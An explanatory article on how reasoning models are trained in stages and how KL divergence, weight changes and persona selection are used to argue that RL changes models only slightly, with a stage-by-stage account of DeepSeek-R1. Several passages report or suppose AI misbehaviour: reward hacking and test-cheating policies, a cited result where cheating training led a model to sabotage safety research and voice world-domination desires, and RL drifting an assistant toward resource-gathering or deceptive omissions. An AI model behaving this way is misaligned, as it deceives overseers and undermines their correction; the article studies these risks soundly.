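# Multistage training of reasoning models and the problem of measuring how far reinforcement learning has moved them

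## Background: training stages and ways to measure change between checkpoints

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models in stages. During each stage, they adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to continue a text in a particular way, and occasionally save a copy of them, called a checkpoint. For the next stage, they load the last checkpoint and train it on different data or toward a different goal. A model's weight lineage is the chain of checkpoints from which its parameters came.

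The Allen Institute for AI publishes such a chain for Olmo 3, an open family of models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four public checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter version: a base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response), and the finished "Instruct" model, produced by a last round of reinforcement learning (RL). Comparing the Instruct model with each of the first three gives three different answers to how far training moved it. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025 whose recipe many developers copied, has a longer and less regular chain.

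### What each stage takes in and puts out

Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from the web. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about senators, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model's pretrained prior is the distribution over text and behaviour that it learned from pretraining, before later training shifts it.

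Mid-training keeps pretraining's next-token objective but changes the data. *OctoThinker* (2025) and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) both acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition, and both describe a stage that uses less data than pretraining and more than the fine-tuning that follows. The data lean toward mathematics, code, instructions and, often, worked reasoning. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models went through about 60 billion tokens of mid-training, with roughly 40% of the budget on logic and reasoning, including explicit chains of thought. Solar Open's mid-training used 1,150 billion tokens, and other models wrote about half of the reasoning data (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026).

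A base model is the checkpoint that a developer releases or uses as the product of pretraining, and it can already have gone through mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The developers use the name Olmo 3 Base only for the model that results from all three stages.

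Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a checkpoint to reproduce example responses to prompts, token by token, so that the resulting model answers in the same style. According to Lambert, SFT datasets have grown from about 10,000 examples in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early recipe, to about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Developers of reasoning models often begin with a cold start, a first round of SFT on long reasoning traces, so that RL starts from a model that already reasons in the desired form.

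If another model wrote the responses, the same procedure is called distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In some versions, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the token the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained using the teacher's probabilities for that text. In all these versions, the student's parameters come from its own earlier checkpoints, but its training data come at least partly from the teacher. A list of checkpoints therefore doesn't show the data lineage, which is the chain of models whose outputs became training data.

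Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not require an outside teacher. A checkpoint generates many responses to each prompt (Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more), and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The developers keep only the best responses and use them for SFT, which produces the next checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a checkpoint, a set of questions and a program that checks answers. It needs no example responses. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. Training makes the rewarded responses more probable, and the cycle repeats with new responses from the updated model.

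### The reinforcement-learning objective and GRPO

In the vocabulary of RL the model is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

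The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen checkpoint that is usually the one the run started from. KL, defined below, measures how much two distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because a model trained hard to raise a reward can lose general abilities or start producing useless text that scores well.

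The KL penalty coefficient β varies widely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a value of 0.001 for the model DeepSeek-R1, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two values are only loosely comparable because implementations differ in reward scale and averaging rules, but these differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course, Lambert observes that many RLVR recipes for reasoning have no KL term.

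Most RLVR runs optimise this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, or with a close variant. One GRPO update works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The checker scores each answer, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no answer stands out and the question teaches nothing.
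3. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the rest, within a limit. With a clip setting ε of 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good answer once it is 20% more probable than when the model sampled it.
4. The algorithm subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

In symbols, with $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)/\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)$ for answer $o_i$ to question $q$ in a group of size $G$:

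$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

This formula uses two earlier versions of the model. The clip compares the current model with π_old, the version that wrote the present batch of answers, which may be only one or a few updates old. The penalty compares it with π_ref, which can be thousands of updates old. The model can stay within the clip range on every batch and still end up far from where it started, because π_old also changes during training. Lambert reports that in 2026 recipes for models that use tools, developers have been dropping the penalty and tightening control over the gap between the model in training and the model that produced the samples. This keeps training stable but does not limit the total distance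 from the starting model.

Even with a KL penalty, the coefficient β does not determine how far the model moves. GRPO estimates the KL from samples and places the estimate directly in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this yields biased gradients, so the optimiser does not follow the slope of the stated objective. Training was still stable in their experiments with standard (on-policy) sampling, but anyone who wants to know how far the model has moved has to measure it after training.

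### KL divergence, with an example

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{z} P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero when P and Q are identical and has no upper limit.

Suppose a model opens its answer to some question in one of two ways: it restates the problem or it starts calculating. Before RL it restates the problem 10% of the time, after RL 50%. The divergence of the new model from the old is

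$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.805 - 0.294 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

In the other direction it is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} = -0.161 + 0.529 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats.}$$

KL is not symmetric, so the order of the models matters. KL(new‖old), the direction used in the RL penalty, averages over the new model's text and grows large when the new model does things the old one would hardly ever have done. A study that reports only this direction can miss lost behaviour. KL(old‖new) averages over the old model's text and grows large when the new model has almost stopped doing things the old one did, but it can miss new behaviour when reported alone. KL also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence from the first model to the last can exceed the sum of the divergences of the two steps between them. For both reasons, KL is not a distance in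 the mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

### Per token, per response, and on which prompts

A response is a long sequence of choices, and researchers report KL both for single tokens and for whole responses. The chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states for this setting, connects the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

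The divergence of the whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the same change can look negligible per token and enormous per response. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, after 500 steps, measured 0.071 nats per token for ordinary RL and 0.059 for its own method, which splits the learning between the weights and the prompt. Over an illustrative response of 1,000 tokens, 0.071 nats per token adds up to 71 nats, which means that a typical response is about 10³¹ times more probable under the trained model than under the starting model. The change may be less dramatic than that ratio suggests, because a faint preference for different phrasing at every token can produce the same total as a complete change of approach at a few of them.

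Whether RL changed many tokens slightly or a few tokens heavily matters more than the total change, and an average conceals the difference. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained descendants on competition mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2. The divergence from the base was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions in one descendant and more than 98% in the other. Yet substituting a small fraction of tokens from the RL model as the base model wrote raised accuracy to the RL model's level, and substituting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RL model's text removed the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found much of the difference near the opening of the response, after which KL drops sharply. A large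 change confined to the first sentence of a 4,000-token answer barely affects the per-token average, even if that sentence is decisive.

Both figures are also averages over prompts, and a low KL on one set of prompts does not guarantee a low KL on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison between several models trained on mathematics by RL alone and their base models. On XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the trained models' internal activations were almost identical to those of their base models (cosine similarity of 0.9998 or higher). This is good evidence about prompts like those in XSTest, but not about mathematics prompts, which the models were trained on, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about RL in general.

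Large changes in rare situations are harder to detect. If a behaviour comes up on one prompt in 10,000 and RL has changed the response there by 50 nats, that change adds only 0.005 nats to the average KL per response, which no one would notice on a training chart.

### Three things that can drift

Drift, in what follows, means change relative to a named earlier checkpoint, and it can be change in any of three things.

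The first way to measure change is to compare the weights. With both checkpoints, one can subtract one set of parameters from the other and report the size of the difference, or the share of parameters that changed. This measurement is exact and needs no prompts, but it is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects on what a model writes.

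Outputs, the probabilities a model gives to different texts, are what KL measures, always on some chosen set of prompts.

Dispositions are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, for example to refuse, to deceive or to defer to the user. A familiar case is sycophancy, which Lambert describes as a propensity to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers measure dispositions with behavioural tests, which cover only the situations that someone thought to include. People who argue about risk care about dispositions, and weights and outputs serve mostly as imperfect stand-ins for them. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) accordingly treats behavioural drift and drift in a model's internal representations as separate dimensions. It also adds a KL penalty to SFT to test whether anchoring the model to its starting point reduces drift during SFT.

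The small-update argument for optimism about AI risk is that RL changes a pretrained model too little to replace the dispositions it got from pretraining. A claim that RL changed a model little is incomplete without the checkpoint used for comparison. Olmo 3 Instruct could be very close to the DPO checkpoint from which its RL run began but far from Olmo 3 Base, and farther still from the model before mid-training. Published numbers do not settle the matter by themselves, because they measure change from different starting points. The "base model" in *Learning, Fast and Slow* is an Instruct model that had been through SFT, DPO and RL before the experiment started. The reference policy in a KL penalty is most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint, and DeepSeek's developers replaced theirs repeatedly during a run. A small KL from such a reference policy does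 not account for changes made in earlier training.

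## Why reinforcement learning is said to change a model only slightly

People who find the small-update argument reassuring usually believe that a model that learns by imitating human text picks up roughly human dispositions, including some decency, while a model that learns by maximising a reward tends to pursue it ruthlessly. Four kinds of evidence support the claim that RL contributes little: the small amount of information in a reward, the low KL divergence between models before and after RL, the small share of weights that change, and the human-like characters that AI assistants seem to play.

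### How much information a reward carries

During pretraining, the model is given the correct next token at every position. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model could learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the information needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already predicts text well has less left to learn, and Ord's figure for most of pretraining is about 3 bits per token.

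RL on checkable tasks provides far less. The model writes a whole response and finds out only whether it passed. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at 1 bit when the model passes half the time and falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, so training on answers of that length yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses at a million output tokens per attempt, or less than one bit per million tokens.

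Ord was writing about scaling and makes no claim about dispositions. He expects RL to give models depth in the tasks they train on and less breadth elsewhere. He also warns that his numbers are upper bounds. A model may learn less from text than the text contains, graded rewards could carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

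Proponents of the small-update argument suggest that even if RL uses half of a developer's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information, and perhaps 0.01% of the change in the weights. The second figure does not follow from the first. In GRPO, one pass mark raises the probability of every token in the passing answer, so a single bit can produce thousands of contributions to the gradient. A low bit count limits how precisely rewards can specify the result, but the weights can still change a lot.

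A better version of the argument counts "bits of selection", meaning how much each kind of training raises the chance of success. Suppose a network with random weights would solve some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Then

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits from imitation}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10 \text{ bits from RL.}$$

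The probabilities are invented, but a lopsided result is hard to avoid when starting from random weights, because most of the 322 bits come from learning things like how to write grammatical sentences. RL's share grows with the length of the task. If a problem needs 20 correct steps and RL raises the success rate of each step from 10% to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Proponents can answer that a longer task is harder for the random network too, so imitation still contributes far more bits.

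The count is weak evidence about goals, though. Most of what a model learns from text is facts, and many of them, such as which pastry a particular bakery sells, have no bearing on whether it is safe. A goal may take very few bits to specify. Picking one character out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, which is all that RL contributes in the example above. Even at one bit per million tokens, RL could supply 10 bits in ten million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of model training. Actual selection would be slower, since rewards can only separate characters that earn different scores. Defenders of the argument add that goals also come from pretraining, since a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has already learned something goal-like from people. Goals may well begin in pretraining, but that doesn't limit how much a few bits that bear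 on goals can change them later.

This worry is more than theoretical, because RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces clear gains in ten. One explanation for this speed, which accepts Ord's arithmetic, is that most of the many bits in pretraining have nothing to do with any given task, while the reward's single bit is entirely about success. This would also explain why rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which gives the model a training signal at every token, tends to work less well than RL. On the same account, RL can only reach behaviour a few bits away from where it starts, so developers first use mid-training to bring the model within that range. Mid-training then makes part of the change that RL would otherwise have to make.

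Models' chains of thought also remain mostly recognisable human prose, even though rewards usually depend on the final answer and nothing in RL therefore keeps the reasoning in plain language. This is decent evidence that RL has not transformed these models completely. It is weaker evidence about their dispositions, because a readable chain of thought can omit or misrepresent what led to the answer.

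Someone can accept that imitation shapes a model much more than RL does and still be pessimistic. On one view, language models get their niceness from imitation, and RL dilutes it at a rate nobody knows. If a comparatively small amount of RL already produces visible reward-seeking misbehaviour, that is bad news, because developers keep adding more RL.

### Why RL tends to stay close in KL

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared RL with SFT directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. For both methods they trained dozens of models under different settings, and the RL runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated skills. RL models that had improved on the new task kept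 nearly all of their old abilities, while SFT models with similar gains lost more of theirs, most of all in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new), measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for three measures of weight change. In the language models it accounted for 71%. In the toy experiment, the researchers could also calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, which stay close to the model because the model generates them.

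A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model with distribution *p* answers a question correctly with probability *P*. Throw away the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions, which gives the distribution $q^*(y) = p(y)/P$. For any distribution *q* that contains only right answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \ln\frac{1}{P}$$

Since KL is never negative, *q\** is the closest perfect policy to the original model. It lies 1.39 nats away if the original model was right 25% of the time, and 6.9 nats away if it was right 0.1% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO, converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent. The proof assumes pass/fail rewards, a finite set of responses and a convex set of available policies. Neural networks generally do not satisfy the convexity assumption,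 so the theorem is better read as explaining a tendency than as guaranteeing a result.

The theorem also concerns KL(new‖old), whereas the forgetting result uses KL(old‖new), which goes to infinity as the probability of the wrong answers approaches zero. The theorem therefore explains why RL picks nearby solutions, but not, by itself, why RL forgets less.

The rewarded policy closest to the starting model is not always a good one. Suppose the starting model solves a hard programming problem honestly 0.01% of the time and writes code that fools the tests 1% of the time. The closest policy that always passes the tests keeps the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions, so it cheats in 99% of its answers, even though its KL divergence from the starting model is only 4.6 nats.

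Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They too found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and they traced the difference to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. But the correlation between KL(old‖new) and lost accuracy on other tasks was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in lost accuracy.

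In these experiments, the KL measured for a single run does not reliably indicate how much accuracy the model lost on other tasks. GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle moved Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by a KL of 70.6 without reducing its accuracy elsewhere. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct moved by only 3.0 under SFT on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on other tasks fell by 14 points. The researchers estimated KL from 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the scatter.

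Chen and colleagues also simulated the process with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When they moved the target for the new task far enough away, RL began to cause forgetting as well. RL seems to keep a model close to its starting point when a good solution is available nearby.

Both sets of language-model experiments started from instruction-tuned models, and each run trained on one kind of task. The tests after training mostly measured ability. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks but averaged the scores with those from other tasks, so the headline figures do not show whether the models' dispositions changed.

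### Why most weights appear not to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after RL, parameter by parameter. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% had not changed. SFT left only 6 to 15% of parameters unchanged.

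The range covers more than RL in the usual sense, because six of the ten models learned from preference data with DPO or similar methods. For the four that trained on fresh samples of their own, the figures range from 68.5% to 86.0%. Eight of the ten runs started from a model that had already been through SFT, and R1-Zero was one of the two that did not. The 14% of R1-Zero's parameters that changed total more than 90 billion and are spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices.

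Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on text the model already finds likely. When they used supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, to train a Qwen model on its own correct answers, about 91% of the parameters stayed the same. When they ran DPO on responses unlike the model's own, only about 7% stayed the same. Removing the KL penalty and clipping from a GRPO run had little effect on the pattern.

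Later work found that rounding accounts for much of the apparent lack of change in the weights. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical optimiser step moves the weight by roughly that amount, so the stored value would change only after about 80 steps in the same direction. RL needs low learning rates to stay stable, which keeps most updates below the threshold.

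Experiments support this. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed just as well, but no parameters stayed unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in five RL setups on a 30-billion-parameter model, the 16-bit copies of the weights hardly changed at each step, while the 32-bit originals did change.

The earlier count used a fixed tolerance, which could miss real changes in very small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged parameters with a test suited to 16-bit numbers. They found that 36 to 92% of parameters stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The RL figures were lower than in the earlier count, but still higher than those for SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in the RL updates.

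Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Training software normally accumulates small updates in 32-bit precision, so repeated updates to a weight in the same direction should eventually become visible. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and the visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict (0.58 against about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a typical layer). RL also changed the main directions of the weight matrices less than SFT did. RL therefore makes small changes to many weights, in a pattern that depends on the starting model, rather than leaving most of the model untouched as originally described.

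### Choosing among characters learned in pretraining

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in *The persona selection model* that a model that learns to predict text must learn to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. On this account, post-training then refines one such character, the Assistant, without "fundamentally changing its nature", so the result is still a human-like character, but a more specific one. This argument does not depend on the size of the update.

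The main evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the persona account, training had made the Assistant more likely to be the sort of character who cheats, and such characters tend to have other bad traits. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating.

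Bayes' rule illustrates the mechanism, here with invented numbers. Suppose the model initially assigns a 2% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious character cheats unasked half the time and a decent one 1% of the time. After one example of unrequested cheating, the probability of malice rises to about 50%. If the user asked for the cheat and both characters would have complied equally often, the probability stays at 2%. In the first case, a single example changes the Assistant's character drastically but keeps it within the range of human characters. Persona selection limits training to producing characters within that range, which includes some very unpleasant ones.

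Sceptics complain that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on insecure code had left models harmless, supporters could have cited that as confirmation too. Supporters reply that the training examples in the best-known experiment looked far more deliberate than ordinary careless mistakes. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than either side's interpretation of past results.

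Anthropic is unsure whether the account is complete, because post-training might also create goals that belong to no character. Post-training had already grown substantially during 2025, and Anthropic worries that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like. Its researchers had not noticed the account becoming less useful over that year, but they thought it could.

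A more pointed objection is that heavy reinforcement learning can distort a character without replacing it. Training for success at long tasks might gradually change what the Assistant means by "honest", so that convenient omissions no longer count as lies. It might also teach the Assistant to gather resources or impress its overseers in order to be helpful, until it pursues those things for their own sake. Each version would closely resemble the one before, but the last might resemble no character in the pretraining data. Evidence that training begins by selecting a human-like character does not rule this out, because the distortion would come after much more training.

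### One RL run or the whole pipeline

The four arguments cover different stretches of training:

| Argument | What it measures | Starting point | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Bits available from text and from rewards | Random weights, in the selection example | All imitation compared with all RL |
| Closeness in KL | Change in outputs on the new task | Instruction-tuned models | One RL run |
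| Sparse weight changes | Share of stored weights that stay the same | Mostly SFT or instruction-tuned models; a base model for R1-Zero | One run of RL or preference training |
| Persona selection | The kind of character the model plays | The pretrained model | All of post-training |

The figures for KL and weights come from single runs, so they cannot support a conclusion about a finished model that has also been through several rounds of SFT. The same studies found that SFT usually changes a model much more than RL does. The information argument covers the whole pipeline, but it counts SFT as imitation even when the examples came from a model trained with RL (some proponents make an exception when another company did that RL). Persona selection is the only one of the four arguments that directly compares the finished assistant with the pretrained model, but it does not measure the distance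 between them.

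## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of SFT and two of RL, and a separate model, R1-Zero, supplied the reasoning traces for the first SFT round. DeepSeek outlined the recipe in January 2025 and later published an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* with most of the training settings and scores for the intermediate checkpoints, which it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The weights of all these models derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

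| Stage | Starts from | Produces | Learning rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without SFT | V3-Base | R1-Zero | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,400 steps |
| Cold-start SFT | V3-Base | Dev1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2–3 passes over thousands of examples |
| First RL stage | Dev1 | Dev2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Not published |
| Second SFT round | V3-Base | Dev3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 passes over about 800,000 examples |
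| Second RL stage | Dev3 | R1 | Mostly the first RL stage's settings | 1,700 steps |

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on the base model

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on V3-Base. It used a short template to tell the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, with no advice on how to reason. The reward had one part for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models because it had found that a policy may learn to exploit their flaws during a long training run.

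Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so over 10,400 steps the model trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. It generated them in batches of 8,192, enough for 16 steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from V3-Base only for the first 400 steps.

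The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The January 2025 version of the paper gave a final figure of 71.0%, which older accounts repeat.) Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. "Wait", the word most associated with this kind of model, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A measurement of drift taken halfway through the run would have missed that spike.

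R1-Zero also got worse in some respects. It mixed languages within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The only instruction-following that R1-Zero's training rewarded was the use of the tags.

### The cold start

To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with SFT. The examples came mostly from R1-Zero, after heavy editing:

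1. R1-Zero wrote several answers to each of thousands of reasoning prompts.
2. DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and readable, using software to compare mathematical expressions and rules to catch repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, with the human versions as examples, and people checked the results.
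5. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek had already built from V3-Base, polished the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary and wrote a summary for the user.

DeepSeek describes the purpose as mainly product design. Users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking aloud in the first person, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that it engineered this vivid style, and that the style does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

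Lambert puts the cold-start set at more than 100,000 examples, while DeepSeek says only "thousands" in both versions of its paper. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set's exact composition remains unknown.

### The first RL stage

The resulting checkpoint, Dev1, then went through RL with the same learning rate and KL coefficient as R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports setting the clip parameter ε to 10 for this stage, far above the 0.2 in the earlier example. The objective therefore favors raising a good answer's probability until it is 11 times what it was when the model sampled the answer. The lower limit, 1 − 10 = −9, has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. With limits this loose, the clip does little to keep even a single update small. DeepSeek found that smaller values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and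 hurt performance, while larger values could make training unstable.

DeepSeek also added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, consistency fell steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

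DeepSeek filtered out unreadable traces, had people and another model rewrite the rest, and then rewarded R1 for staying in one language. These steps weaken the argument from readable chains of thought, which assumes that nothing in RL keeps them readable. R1-Zero is the better test because it was trained without these steps, and its reasoning became harder to read.

DeepSeek does not give the number of steps in this stage. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 processors, and all of R1's training took roughly 80 hours on the same hardware. At R1-Zero's average pace, 80 hours would cover about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the 1,700 steps of the second RL stage leaves at most about 2,500 for the first. The true number is probably lower, because the 80 hours may include both rounds of SFT, and because R1-Zero's early answers were short and quick to generate, which raised its average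 pace.

### The 800,000 examples and the return to the base model

After the first RL stage converged, DeepSeek used the final checkpoint, Dev2, to generate training data. Dev2 answered each of a large set of reasoning prompts several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. A simple program could not check the answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek-V3 compared Dev2's answers with reference answers. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 examples.

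Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. DeepSeek took many of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For some tasks it had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but not for simple messages such as "hello".

The full set has 804,745 examples:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
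|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The general examples make up 22% of the set but only 6% of its 4.3 billion tokens, so most of the training signal came from the long reasoning traces, most of them from Dev2.

Published summaries disagree about which model DeepSeek trained on this set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says it was the checkpoint from the first RL stage, while Marjanović and colleagues say training restarted from V3-Base. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) does not specify the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a two-stage pipeline, a cold start followed by GRPO, so the question does not arise.

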